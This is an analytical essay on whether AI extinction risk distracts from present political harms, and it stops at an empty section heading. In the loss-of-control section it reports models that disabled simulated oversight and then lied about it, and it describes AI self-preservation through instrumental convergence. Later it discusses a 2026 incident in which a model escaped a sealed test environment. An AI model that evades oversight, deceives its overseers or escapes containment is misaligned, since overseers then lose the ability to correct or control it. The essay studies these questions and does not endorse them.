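# Is AI extinction risk a distraction from familiar political problems, or a different kind of risk?

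## What the dispute is about

AI extinction risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes the death of every human being. Many prominent AI researchers take it seriously, as do the heads of several companies that build the most capable systems. Their critics make two complaints. One is that talk of extinction takes attention and money away from harms AI is already doing, such as biased welfare decisions or the spread of false information. The other is that AI's dangers come from long-familiar problems of liberal democracies (companies with too much power, regulators with too little), so the remedies are familiar too. The opposing view is that people could lose control of very capable AI in a way that no reform of companies or regulators would prevent.

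The best-known warning is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety on 30 May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority ..." Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, signed it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who run three of the leading AI companies, also signed. Meta's leaders did not. Roose (2023) reported more than 350 signers in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*.

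Some people suspected that the sentence was an industry ploy to hype its products or shape regulation. The list of signers does not fit that theory well, since it includes the environmentalist Bill McKibben, the Harvard law professor Laurence Tribe and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister. Brauner and Chan add in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that most signers were academics who did not work for industry, though the two are hardly neutral, since they helped draft the sentence and collect the signatures.

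The sentence gives no probability, date or mechanism, so a person could think extinction quite unlikely and still sign. It also lists extinction beside other large dangers without ranking it above them. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisers said it was crucial to deal with the damage AI is already doing.

### Extinction, existential and catastrophic risk

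Extinction risk is the chance that every human dies. Existential risk also includes the chance of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, a definition close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's. An unending worldwide tyranny would qualify, even with billions of people alive under it. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom excludes a Nazi-style empire that falls after ten years and a conventional world war, because humanity could eventually recover from either. Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large-scale harm that humanity would survive, such as a million deaths.

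The distinctions between these terms can matter a good deal. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the 99% war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because killing the last 1% would also prevent all future generations. Someone can reject Parfit's ranking and still see that the two wars are different events.

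Usage is much looser than this. A 2022 US law, quoted in Pielke's *Global Existential Risks*, uses "existential risk" to mean only human extinction. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) recommend the same narrow meaning for AI because, they say, most of the debate is about extinction. They also find that both alarmed and sceptical writers switch between "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" without saying whether they mean different things. The narrow meaning leaves out permanent tyranny, though, which is one of the outcomes people fear from AI. "Catastrophic" is used even more loosely. Under California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), it covers the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage.

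People can mistake estimates of catastrophic AI risk for estimates of extinction risk. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds, and the experts could read each other's reasons and revise their ratings. The panel put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 from AI systems with dangerous capabilities at 21.5%, assuming that governments and companies add no new safeguards. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable damage to things like democratic norms, so a failure that killed no one could qualify. For extinction, Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance from AI at roughly 3% over the whole century.

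Surveys of AI researchers can similarly be misread as measuring extinction risk alone. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The question covers existential risk in the wide sense, so the results combine researchers who expect no survivors with those who expect people to survive with no say over anything. Yet *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) presents a mean from a 2023 researcher survey simply as "extinction risk". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), written during the public quarrel of that September, sets Hinton's 10–20% for extinction beside Amodei's 25% for things going "really, really badly", a phrase vague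 enough to include many other outcomes.

### The loss-of-control argument

The main argument that AI could cause extinction concerns loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. Definitions differ on whether people could regain control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found that the European Union's code of practice for AI models allows for this, while most other accounts treat it as very difficult or impossible. They therefore separate a "bounded" loss, which people could contain with great effort or sacrifice, from a "strict" one that is permanent and as severe as extinction.

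The argument has four steps. It does not require AI to be conscious or hostile, and a "goal" here means whatever outcome a system's behaviour steadily pushes towards.

First, it is hard to specify an AI system's goals or instil them. The resulting mismatch between what the system pursues and what its makers or users want is called misalignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways this happens. Developers may reward a poor stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human judges that they were right, but did not make them more accurate. The system may also draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent walked past it to the old spot. Both experiments are small and harmless, but the second shows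 that misalignment can occur even in a simple task.

Second, keeping power and resources is useful for many different goals. A system cannot finish any task once it is switched off, and extra money, computing power or access helps with nearly every task. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that, for this reason, agents with very different goals will share intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. How far this holds for real systems is disputed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) accepts that such aims could arise, but stresses that how far the thesis holds depends on the system and the limits around it.

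Third, AI may become more capable than we are. The extreme case is superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described how it could arise. A machine that can improve machines builds a better one, which is better at improving machines, and so on. This now looks like more than speculation, since Axios counts the ability to speed up AI research among the past year's leaps. The argument may not need superintelligence, however. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that more limited systems can also be hard to control once enough people use them or important decisions depend on them.

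Fourth, people who noticed the mismatch would try to retrain the system or shut it down, but they might fail. If the second step is right, stopping them would serve almost any goal the system had, and if the third is right, the system might be able to do it. Weak versions of this behaviour have appeared in laboratories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that, when told to reach a goal "at all costs", disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. Whether anything similar becomes dangerous outside a laboratory also depends on where people install the system, what it can reach and what they permit it to do. Companies make those decisions under competitive pressure, with or without regulators watching, so even the most technical version of the argument involves politics.

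Losing control of AI would not necessarily lead to extinction. People live all over the planet in very different circumstances, and some might adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. An argument that extinction would follow has to explain why people would be unable to stop the disaster, survive it or adapt to it, and Sienicki and Sienicki insist that evidence for one step in such an argument is not evidence for the next. Experts disagree widely. Some think loss of control could plausibly lead to extinction, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would detect the problem in time.

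AI could also lead to disaster without being misaligned. Malicious people could use it to kill on a huge scale, most obviously by designing a new pathogen. A small group could use it to take permanent control of a country or the world. This would be the extreme form of concentration of power, in which a few people come to hold economic, political or military control. Humanity could also hand over one decision after another to AI until it had no realistic way of taking them back, even without an accident or attack.

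### The political problems that democracies already know

Liberal democracy means majority rule limited by individual rights, separated powers and regular elections. The problems critics have in mind are corporate power, inequality, discrimination, surveillance, disinformation and weak regulation. Liberal democracies have struggled with these since long before AI, and AI gives each of them a new form.

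Corporate power is the most common theme. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) attributes to Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, two prominent critics of the technology industry, the view that stories of a machine takeover distract the public and regulators from the economic and computing power a few firms are amassing. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* lists more problems, including mass surveillance, disinformation, military misuse and an economic system unfit for a world full of AI. Another worry is that inequality will grow as income shifts from workers to the shareholders of firms that make or use AI, and as rich countries benefit well before poor ones do.

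Some of the harm has already happened. The Dutch tax administration wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud based on AI risk profiles, and its demands for repayment pushed them into poverty. Regulation is weak partly because many of AI's harms are externalities, meaning they fall on people outside the decision or transaction that causes them. Legal liability for these harms is often unclear, and governments are slow to adapt their rules.

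Both sides of the dispute can use one of Brauner and Chan's examples. A health system used an algorithm to direct care to the patients who needed it most, and measured need by past spending. Because less had historically been spent on Black patients, the algorithm discriminated against them. This is an ordinary case of racial discrimination, but it also shows the first step of the loss-of-control argument on a small scale, because the designers optimised a stand-in for what they wanted. Brauner and Chan conclude that present and future harms share root causes, including unreliable design, competitive pressure and weak accountability, and that people should tackle them together. A critic could instead argue that, if the causes are shared, extinction risk may be only the familiar problem on a larger scale.

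### Three separate questions

It helps to pull apart three questions that people tend to argue about all at once.

The distraction claim is that talk of AI extinction takes attention or resources from harms already happening. In principle, one could settle this by studying news coverage, budgets and legislators' time, without knowing whether AI is dangerous.

The familiar-problem claim is that AI danger is only a case of a known political problem, and that the known remedies would fix it. The distinct-risk claim is that some of the danger would remain even if the known political problems were solved. The way to decide between them is to imagine that a particular remedy has worked, such as breaking up monopolies or redistributing wealth, and ask what danger is left. The remedy has to be specific for a reason Swoboda and colleagues give about a related argument. If every careless or short-sighted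 decision counts as ordinary human failing, then all harm from technology comes from human failing, and the claim is true but uninformative.

Bostrom describes the seriousness of a risk by how many people it threatens, how badly it would affect them and how likely it is, not by how novel it is.

Whether a risk is new and how much attention it deserves are separate questions, so showing that AI risk is an old problem would not show that it is a small one. Bostrom mentions in passing that a change in the structure of empty space, spreading from some remote galaxy, could wipe us out at any moment. That would be new and final, but it is so unlikely that hardly anyone would budget for it. Familiar dangers, on the other hand, can be enormous. The panel that Saeri and colleagues assembled gave inequality and unemployment caused by AI a more than 10% chance of reaching catastrophic scale by 2030,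 even with practical safeguards in place.

Whether talk of extinction risk is a distraction is also a separate question from whether the risk is real. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the outsized attention that superintelligence receives. Someone else might think that a machine takeover is nonsense and that talking about it has done no harm.

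Evidence may help resolve the dispute. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break arguments from a long-running technology podcast into their premises. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about forecasts and about cause and effect. They rarely disagreed about present facts, and the two speakers whose arguments the study compares both regard human extinction as unacceptable. Guests on one technical podcast are a narrow sample, and people who come to AI from civil rights or labour politics may well differ more on values.

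The claim that AI extinction risk is a distraction is the natural one to test first, because it concerns things that people can count. The claim that it is a familiar political problem needs a separate test for each supposed source of the danger, in this order: capitalism, inequality and concentrated power, and failed regulation. If these sources don't explain all of the danger, the next task is to say what makes the rest different. Only then is there something definite to weigh against the harms already happening, and the choice of policies depends on that comparison.

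## Which claims the word "distraction" covers

Critics who call talk of AI extinction risk a distraction may mean that it takes attention from harms AI is causing now. They may also mean that companies promote it for profit, that extinction is too unlikely to discuss, that present harms are more urgent, or that the wrong people end up deciding what AI policy is about. Any of these can be true while the others are false. For instance, a company could profit from an accurate warning, and people could discuss an unlikely danger without neglecting anything else.

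Many critics make several of these claims at once. In June 2023 the science journal *Nature* ran an editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Nature and the machines* quotes and attacks. Swoboda and colleagues summarize the editorial as making two complaints. The first is that doomsday talk feeds a race between nations to develop AI, which encourages investment and weakens calls for regulation. The second is that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Both complaints are about the effects of the talk, not the likelihood of extinction.

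### Taking attention from present harms

The simplest version of the charge is that time and attention are limited. Blake Richards, a computer scientist at McGill University, and three co-authors argued in Noema that governments pass only so many laws a year and that researchers cannot study every risk at once. They added that people take cues from one another about what matters, so interest concentrates on a single subject. If AI extinction risk becomes a global priority, they say, less time and attention will be left for privacy, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers. They object to ranking extinction risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as the 2023 statement did, but they do not want research on it to stop.

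Confirming this claim would require showing that attention to present harms fell because talk of extinction rose. A smaller share of attention would not be enough, because total attention may have grown. For example, suppose all AI stories in newspapers were once about present harms, and newspapers now run three times as many AI stories, a third of them about extinction. Coverage of present harms would have doubled even though its share fell. The claim would fail if people who heard extinction warnings still cared as much about present harms, and legislators kept passing laws about those harms.

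Swoboda and colleagues put the charge into formal shape. Their first premise lists four alleged effects of talking about existential risk:

- Hype about AI and investment in it increase.
- Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation.
- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
- Political leaders focus their legislative proposals on possible future AI.

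The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today. It follows from the two premises that the talk does distract, so anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject at least one of them.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for either one. For each effect, they ask whether the pattern exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would draw effort away from present harms. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But the arrival of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm, so the two could rise together without either causing the other. Executives are prominent in the debate, but they already had money and influence, and tobacco and energy executives used theirs to play down risks. The evidence for the third effect was thin. When Google's Gemini model produced biased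 images in early 2024, the company's chief executive called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline, rather than directing the public's attention to the far future. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

The claim that company leaders seldom direct the public's attention to future dangers is now hard to maintain. Lennard (2026) reports in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk all urged a slowdown in AI development in September 2026 and gave existential risk as their reason. Swoboda and colleagues also have a stake in the debate, since one of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. But their points about cause and effect don't depend on that affiliation or on what company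 leaders say.

The second premise is weaker, because none of the four effects is itself a loss of attention to present harms. Extra investment, for instance, could fund work on biased systems as well as on future systems.

The argument's first premise asserts all four effects together, so disproving any one of them refutes it. A critic could easily repair this, because one effect might be enough. If legislators had stopped writing laws about discrimination in order to write laws about superintelligence, that would be a distraction whatever had happened to investment. The list also omits the mechanism that Richards and his co-authors describe, a shortage of time and attention, so disproving all four effects would not disprove that mechanism.

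Some conflicts between particular policies also remain. Swoboda and colleagues grant that a regulator worried about bias might focus on cleaning up training data, which might do nothing to prevent extinction. Noema gives a clearer example. Limits on the open release of AI models might keep dangerous ones out of circulation, but they could also make it harder to promote transparency or prevent monopolies. People do have to choose in these cases, but "distraction" seems a poor word for the conflict because they can see both policies and argue about which is better.

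The charge is also oddly selective. If it rested only on limited attention, it would apply to nearly any two causes, yet hardly anyone says that campaigning against drunk driving distracts from repairing roads, or that research on biased algorithms distracts from climate change. People usually make the charge when they already think the other concern is mistaken, or distrust those who raise it. Richards and his co-authors are a partial exception, because they apply the same reasoning to asteroid strikes. But they think a big programme of asteroid defence would be a diversion mainly because a strike is improbable.

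The charge of distraction can be true even if people use it selectively. Someone who thinks a disease does not exist will reasonably object to any spending on it. But that disagreement is about whether the disease exists, which spending figures cannot settle.

### Company self-interest

Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, has made the charge of self-interest for years. In 2023, as Swoboda and colleagues report, Gebru called the extinction story a diversion by the same people who were investing heavily in AI companies. Gebru was more specific in an interview with Goodman (2026), *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, saying that technology leaders market their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" while lobbying for self-regulation, so that nobody holds them liable under existing laws. Gebru calls this regulatory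 capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it.

Other critics stress different benefits. In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (Scientific American), Alex Hanna, who works at Gebru's institute, and the linguist Emily Bender argue that corporate laboratories use "pseudoscientific research reports" to direct regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) describes the warnings as a pitch for investment, on the reasoning that a machine that could destroy us all must be worth a massive share of society's resources. Lennard says the talk is convenient for executives whether or not they believe it, and points out that it came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing.

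These two accusations require different evidence. The best proof of insincerity would be private messages in which executives dismissed the danger they described in public. Evidence that the warnings bring in money would be investors saying the warnings persuaded them, or investment that rises after warnings for no other apparent reason. Warnings that harmed the speaker's own interests would count against both accusations, as would attempts by companies to keep warnings quiet.

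The timing does look suspicious. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, observed that the alarm of September 2026 came when AI companies were about to sell shares to the public for the first time. The policies that followed also suited the industry, and they were the kind of self-policing that Gebru's theory predicts. In the summer of 2023, AI executives had given President Biden voluntary commitments that Hanna and Bender call toothless. On 29 September 2026, executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed another set of voluntary standards, this time with President Trump.

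Other facts fit badly with the theory that the warnings are a sales pitch. AI stocks fell during the September warnings, as Lennard acknowledges. A few days of falling prices prove little, but a sales pitch should raise them. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. A company that wanted frightening stories to spread probably wouldn't do that. Warnings also invite rules that cost companies money. When California's governor vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk, he cited the burden on the state's AI companies as one of his reasons.

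Perhaps companies welcome general talk of extinction but resist any binding rule that would follow from it. That would explain most of the evidence on both sides without assuming that anyone is lying.

The motive theory can also become too flexible to test. In November 2026, Gebru told Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, that companies had been amplifying the warnings because they had share listings coming and wanted defence contracts, then added that they were using the warnings as "an excuse not to IPO" (list their shares). If self-interest explains both warnings that help a company list and warnings that help it avoid listing, we cannot test the theory by whether a company lists.

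Gebru also recalled asking Elon Musk in 2015 why he feared AI more than climate change. Musk answered that climate change would not kill every human, while AI could. He gave this answer more than a decade before the listings that supposedly explain it.

### The quarrel of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, a previous employer, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "this is not a marketing stunt". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on preventing misalignment, replied that Coxon was correct, in a post that drew 37 million views. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade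 at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Both posts bear on the motive theory. Coxon told Axios that he would not profit if the warning raised Anthropic's value, because he had left before his shares vested (Pearl, 2026, *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*). He also said that many executives soften their language in the press to sound sensible, and that he heard the same people express fear in private. The sales-pitch theory implies the opposite, that they exaggerate in public. Hubinger's admission was also a poor advertisement for Anthropic, which still employed him.

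The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered two days later in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He defended Coxon against personal attacks and accepted that people at these companies mean what they say. Coxon had spent about three years inside OpenAI and Anthropic and could testify to what people there believe, but Marcus was scathing about the belief itself. Even if a superintelligent machine wanted to take over, he wrote, nobody had explained with any sophistication how that would kill every last person. Marcus also thought that a decade of such warnings had made the leading companies richer and more powerful, with venture capitalists adding billions each time. He gave no figures to separate the effect of the warnings from that of better products, the same gap that Swoboda and colleagues found in the investment argument.

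The science writer Philip Ball also granted that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere. *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) mainly criticized the press. Ball objected that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at 10%. When CNN asked Coxon for a scenario that could end in extinction, Coxon pointed to a recent incident at OpenAI, in which a model under test got out of a supposedly sealed environment and into the data platform Hugging Face. Ball found this answer feeble, which it was as an account of how everyone might die.

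Ball cited a more mundane explanation of the incident from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who said that engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and mistakenly left the model a route to the internet. Ball added that the operators could have switched it off at any time if they had been paying attention. That condition matters because one way to lose control of a system is to stop watching it.

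Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, proposed a different motive. In this account, Coxon belonged to a network of activists before joining either company and, with their help, chose when to speak. The network grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many people in the movement give priority to extinction risk. Yet Goertzel, too, called Coxon's fear heartfelt. Three sharp critics of the warning therefore agreed that Coxon believed it, but objected to its effects, organisation and grounds.

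None of this shows whether the warning is true. A firm that sells flood barriers profits when people fear floods, but its profits don't affect whether the river rises. Motive matters when we have to take someone's word for something. Nobody but Hubinger can check where the 10% came from, so it is fair to ask what he stands to gain. But even a hostile reader can test an argument or an experiment without trusting its author.

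If a financial interest were enough to dismiss the warnings about extinction, it would also be enough to dismiss the reassurances. Nick Clegg was Meta's president of global affairs when he said that current problems with AI deserve our full attention, and one of Richards's co-authors in Noema is a vice president at Google.

### Too unlikely to discuss

Richards and his co-authors call extinction by a rogue AI "an extremely unlikely scenario". They compare the case for making it a priority to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. The usual way to weigh a danger is to multiply its probability by the harm it would do. If the harm is infinite, any probability above zero gives an infinite result, and the danger outranks everything else.

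They are right that this is a bad way to set priorities, because it would rank every imaginable route to extinction first and offer no way to choose among them. But the objection applies only to people who combine an infinite loss with a tiny probability. Hubinger does not, and neither does Geoffrey Hinton, who called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable" on British television. A one-in-ten chance would be serious even if the loss were finite. The dispute with them is over whether the number is roughly right.

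Hanna and Bender go further than calling the danger improbable and describe language models as "enormous Magic 8 Balls", after the fortune-telling toy, with no understanding and no ability to reason. If that were so, worrying about a takeover would be silly. But the description no longer fits, because a language model has since got out of a test environment and into another company's platform, which a toy that returns stock answers could not do, however careless its operators were.

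Better evidence would be a worked-out account of how the deaths would happen. Benthall asks for one with a standard formula from risk analysis:

*R = H × E × V*

Here *H* is the probability of a hazard, *E* is the value of whatever is exposed to it, and *V* is how vulnerable the exposed thing is. With extinction, *E* is enormous, so the argument is about *H* and *V*. If AI helps someone design a supervirus, Benthall says, the hazard is the virus, and whether it could kill everyone is a question for virologists. Benthall finds it strange that so much of the alarm is about AI and so little about poor preparation for epidemics.

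This demand is useful, and Marcus's complaint about the missing steps is much the same. Still, AI could raise *H* by making such a virus cheaper to design or available to many more people. Benthall replies that if the virus is feasible, someone would eventually have built it anyway. That may be true, but a delay would still help if vaccines and monitoring improve in the meantime.

Richards and his co-authors name some developments that would change their minds. AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep us alive until mining, manufacturing and shipping could run without us. To kill on a vast scale, a system would also need control of weapons or something like them. They call such steps checkpoints, where people could see the danger coming and intervene. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later checkpoints would work,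 because a superintelligence could manipulate people into giving it what it needed. So the two groups disagree partly about how much warning we would get.

*Nature and the machines* accuses the journal of a serious failure of judgement for ignoring the consequences of being wrong. Worrying needlessly about extinction would waste money and time, possibly a lot of both, but wrongly dismissing the risk could be fatal. This doesn't show that the risk is large, but it does mean that "unlikely" is not by itself a reason to stop discussing it. Anyone who wants the discussion to stop also has to say how unlikely extinction is and how much time and money the discussion would take.

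### Present harms are more urgent

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) gave a careful version of the argument from urgency in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published on the same day as the Center for AI Safety's statement. They say a global priority should be urgent as well as important. If the signatories thought that existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. Those leaders had not done so, and most signatories therefore presumably thought the danger was some way off and depended on a scientific advance that nobody could predict. In that case, the paper argues, harms already happening should come first. It adds that a "rogue human" could use AI to do the same damage long before an AI goes rogue by itself.

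The argument leaves open the possibility that the risk is real, so it is harder to dismiss than the charge of hype. Its weak point is the inference from what people do to what they believe. People may keep building something they think could kill everyone because they expect a less careful rival to build it otherwise. Marcus, a critic of the companies, thinks many insiders have talked themselves into continuing for this reason. By 2026, some insiders were predicting that the danger would arrive within the decade.

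Urgency also depends on how long prevention takes. If a dam will fail in ten years and repairs take nine, the repairs are urgent now, even though nothing has flooded yet. To judge how urgent AI risk is, we need to compare estimates of when dangerous systems might arrive with the time needed to develop safeguards and agree on rules. If work on safeguards could wait until the danger was close and still finish in time, Lazar and colleagues would have the stronger argument.

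Meredith Whittaker treats the question of which AI harms deserve attention first as a matter of justice. In remarks reproduced in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, Whittaker lists people whose lives AI already threatens or harms, including low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people. Whittaker argues that waiting for a threat that also includes "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that the harms to everyone else do not matter until then.

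Part of this claim is moral, and no measurement could refute it. If a government ignored wrongful arrests because it was busy with superintelligence, it would be treating some people's suffering as less important. But the word "wait" also implies a factual claim, that governments are waiting, which people can check. Extinction would also kill every person on Whittaker's list, so concern for them is a reason to care about extinction as well as present harms.

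### Who sets the agenda

The last claim is about who controls the discussion. Lazar and colleagues wrote that the industry leaders who signed the 2023 statement were best placed to use AI to gather wealth and power, and that the rules these leaders proposed would entrench them further. Gebru thinks the warnings carry a coded message that AI will bring utopia if the right people control it and an apocalypse if they do not. Ball argues in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry has set the terms of debate for years, helped by a public assumption that the people who make a technology understand its consequences best.

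Ball adds that the usual language obscures who is responsible. Reports that OpenAI's model had "gone rogue" made the incident sound like a machine's crime, when a company had chosen the test and botched the security. This is a fair complaint about the reporting, but it gives no reason to think the model was harmless. A company that loses control of a system also has more to answer for if the system is dangerous.

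One could test the claim about agenda-setting by counting who testifies to legislatures, whom journalists quote and who drafts the rules. One would also need to show that talk of extinction put those people there. The White House signing in September 2026 is good evidence that company executives have access to policymakers, since every guest named on Goodman's programme was one. It is poor evidence that talk of extinction got them that access, because the guests included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, whose leaders had not signed the extinction statement in 2023. Running a very large technology company seems to have been enough to be invited.

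Of the five claims, this one is the most compatible with believing the danger is real. Someone who thinks AI could kill everybody has an even stronger reason than Gebru to object when the companies building it write their own rules. People who fear extinction could also ask, as Lazar and colleagues do, whether a democratic majority anywhere supports creating such systems at all.

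## Checking whether extinction warnings draw attention from other harms

Extinction warnings could draw attention away from AI's present harms among some groups but not others. For example, voters may worry as much as ever about biased hiring software while a committee that could address it spends months on superintelligence.

An experimenter can test whether extinction warnings make individuals care less about present harms by showing the warnings to some people, chosen at random, and not to others. For public debate, researchers can measure how much people write, read and search about each kind of harm. Nobody can randomise a country's news, so this evidence depends on timing and is easier to misread. For institutions, the evidence is laws, hearings, grants and the working hours of experts. A shift away from present harms would do the most damage in institutions, because these resources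 are scarce and determine who gets help.

### What the warnings do to people's concerns

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one study.

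Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, each with a few lines of text under it. Another read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

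Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, they rated AI's "capability" to cause each of them on a scale from 1 to 5. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this question mixed up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be. So in Study 2, participants separately rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened, both from 1 to 10. In Study 3, they rated capability, likelihood and impact, using both scales for capability.

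The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risk by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3, both well beyond what chance would explain. Ratings on the ten-point scale in Study 3 rose by 0.31, but that result was less certain. These increases matter because the headlines could hardly have distracted people who didn't take them in.

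If the distraction claim is right, the same headlines should have lowered the ratings of immediate harms. These are the effects that Hoes and Gilardi found:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
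| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines did nothing. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, so even if all 69 effects were zero, three or four p-values would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance. The adjusted figures allow for the number of tests.

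Six of the seven effects are increases. Only the rise of 0.18 in Study 1 passes the threshold after adjustment, and it goes against the distraction claim.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2. People who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less if they happened, which is the effect critics fear. The result was strong before adjustment but narrowly missed the 0.05 significance threshold afterwards. That threshold is arbitrary, so the result was still worth checking. Study 3 repeated the question with a larger sample and found a rise of 0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero.

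The gap between the two results is larger than chance would usually produce, though the fall in Study 2 may still have been a fluke. Two differences between the studies could have mattered. Half of Study 2's participants were British, and participants in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while those in Study 3 rated all of them.

Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction, which is weaker than evidence that there is none. The unadjusted p-value for impact in Study 3 was 0.45, which implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way. The true effect could therefore be anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. This rules out a fall as large as the one in Study 2, but not a small one, so the paper's title is stronger than its results justify. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming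 than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones.

The experiments also provide little evidence about the effect of years of coverage. Participants read five headlines once. Someone who sees such headlines every week may grow tired of the whole subject, or more alert to all of it. And by February 2024, everyone in the control group had lived through a year of real headlines about extinction. If those headlines had already distracted people from other harms, the experiments could measure only the slight further distraction that the study's headlines added.

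A more basic limit is that ratings don't force a choice. A participant can rate both bias and extinction ten out of ten, while a legislative committee has limited time for hearings. The first two studies also included rankings and a petition, which require some choice or effort, but the article tests the distraction claim only on the three ratings. The ratings are good evidence that the warnings don't make people dismiss present harms, but they don't show how those people would divide a fixed amount of time or money.

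### Public debate

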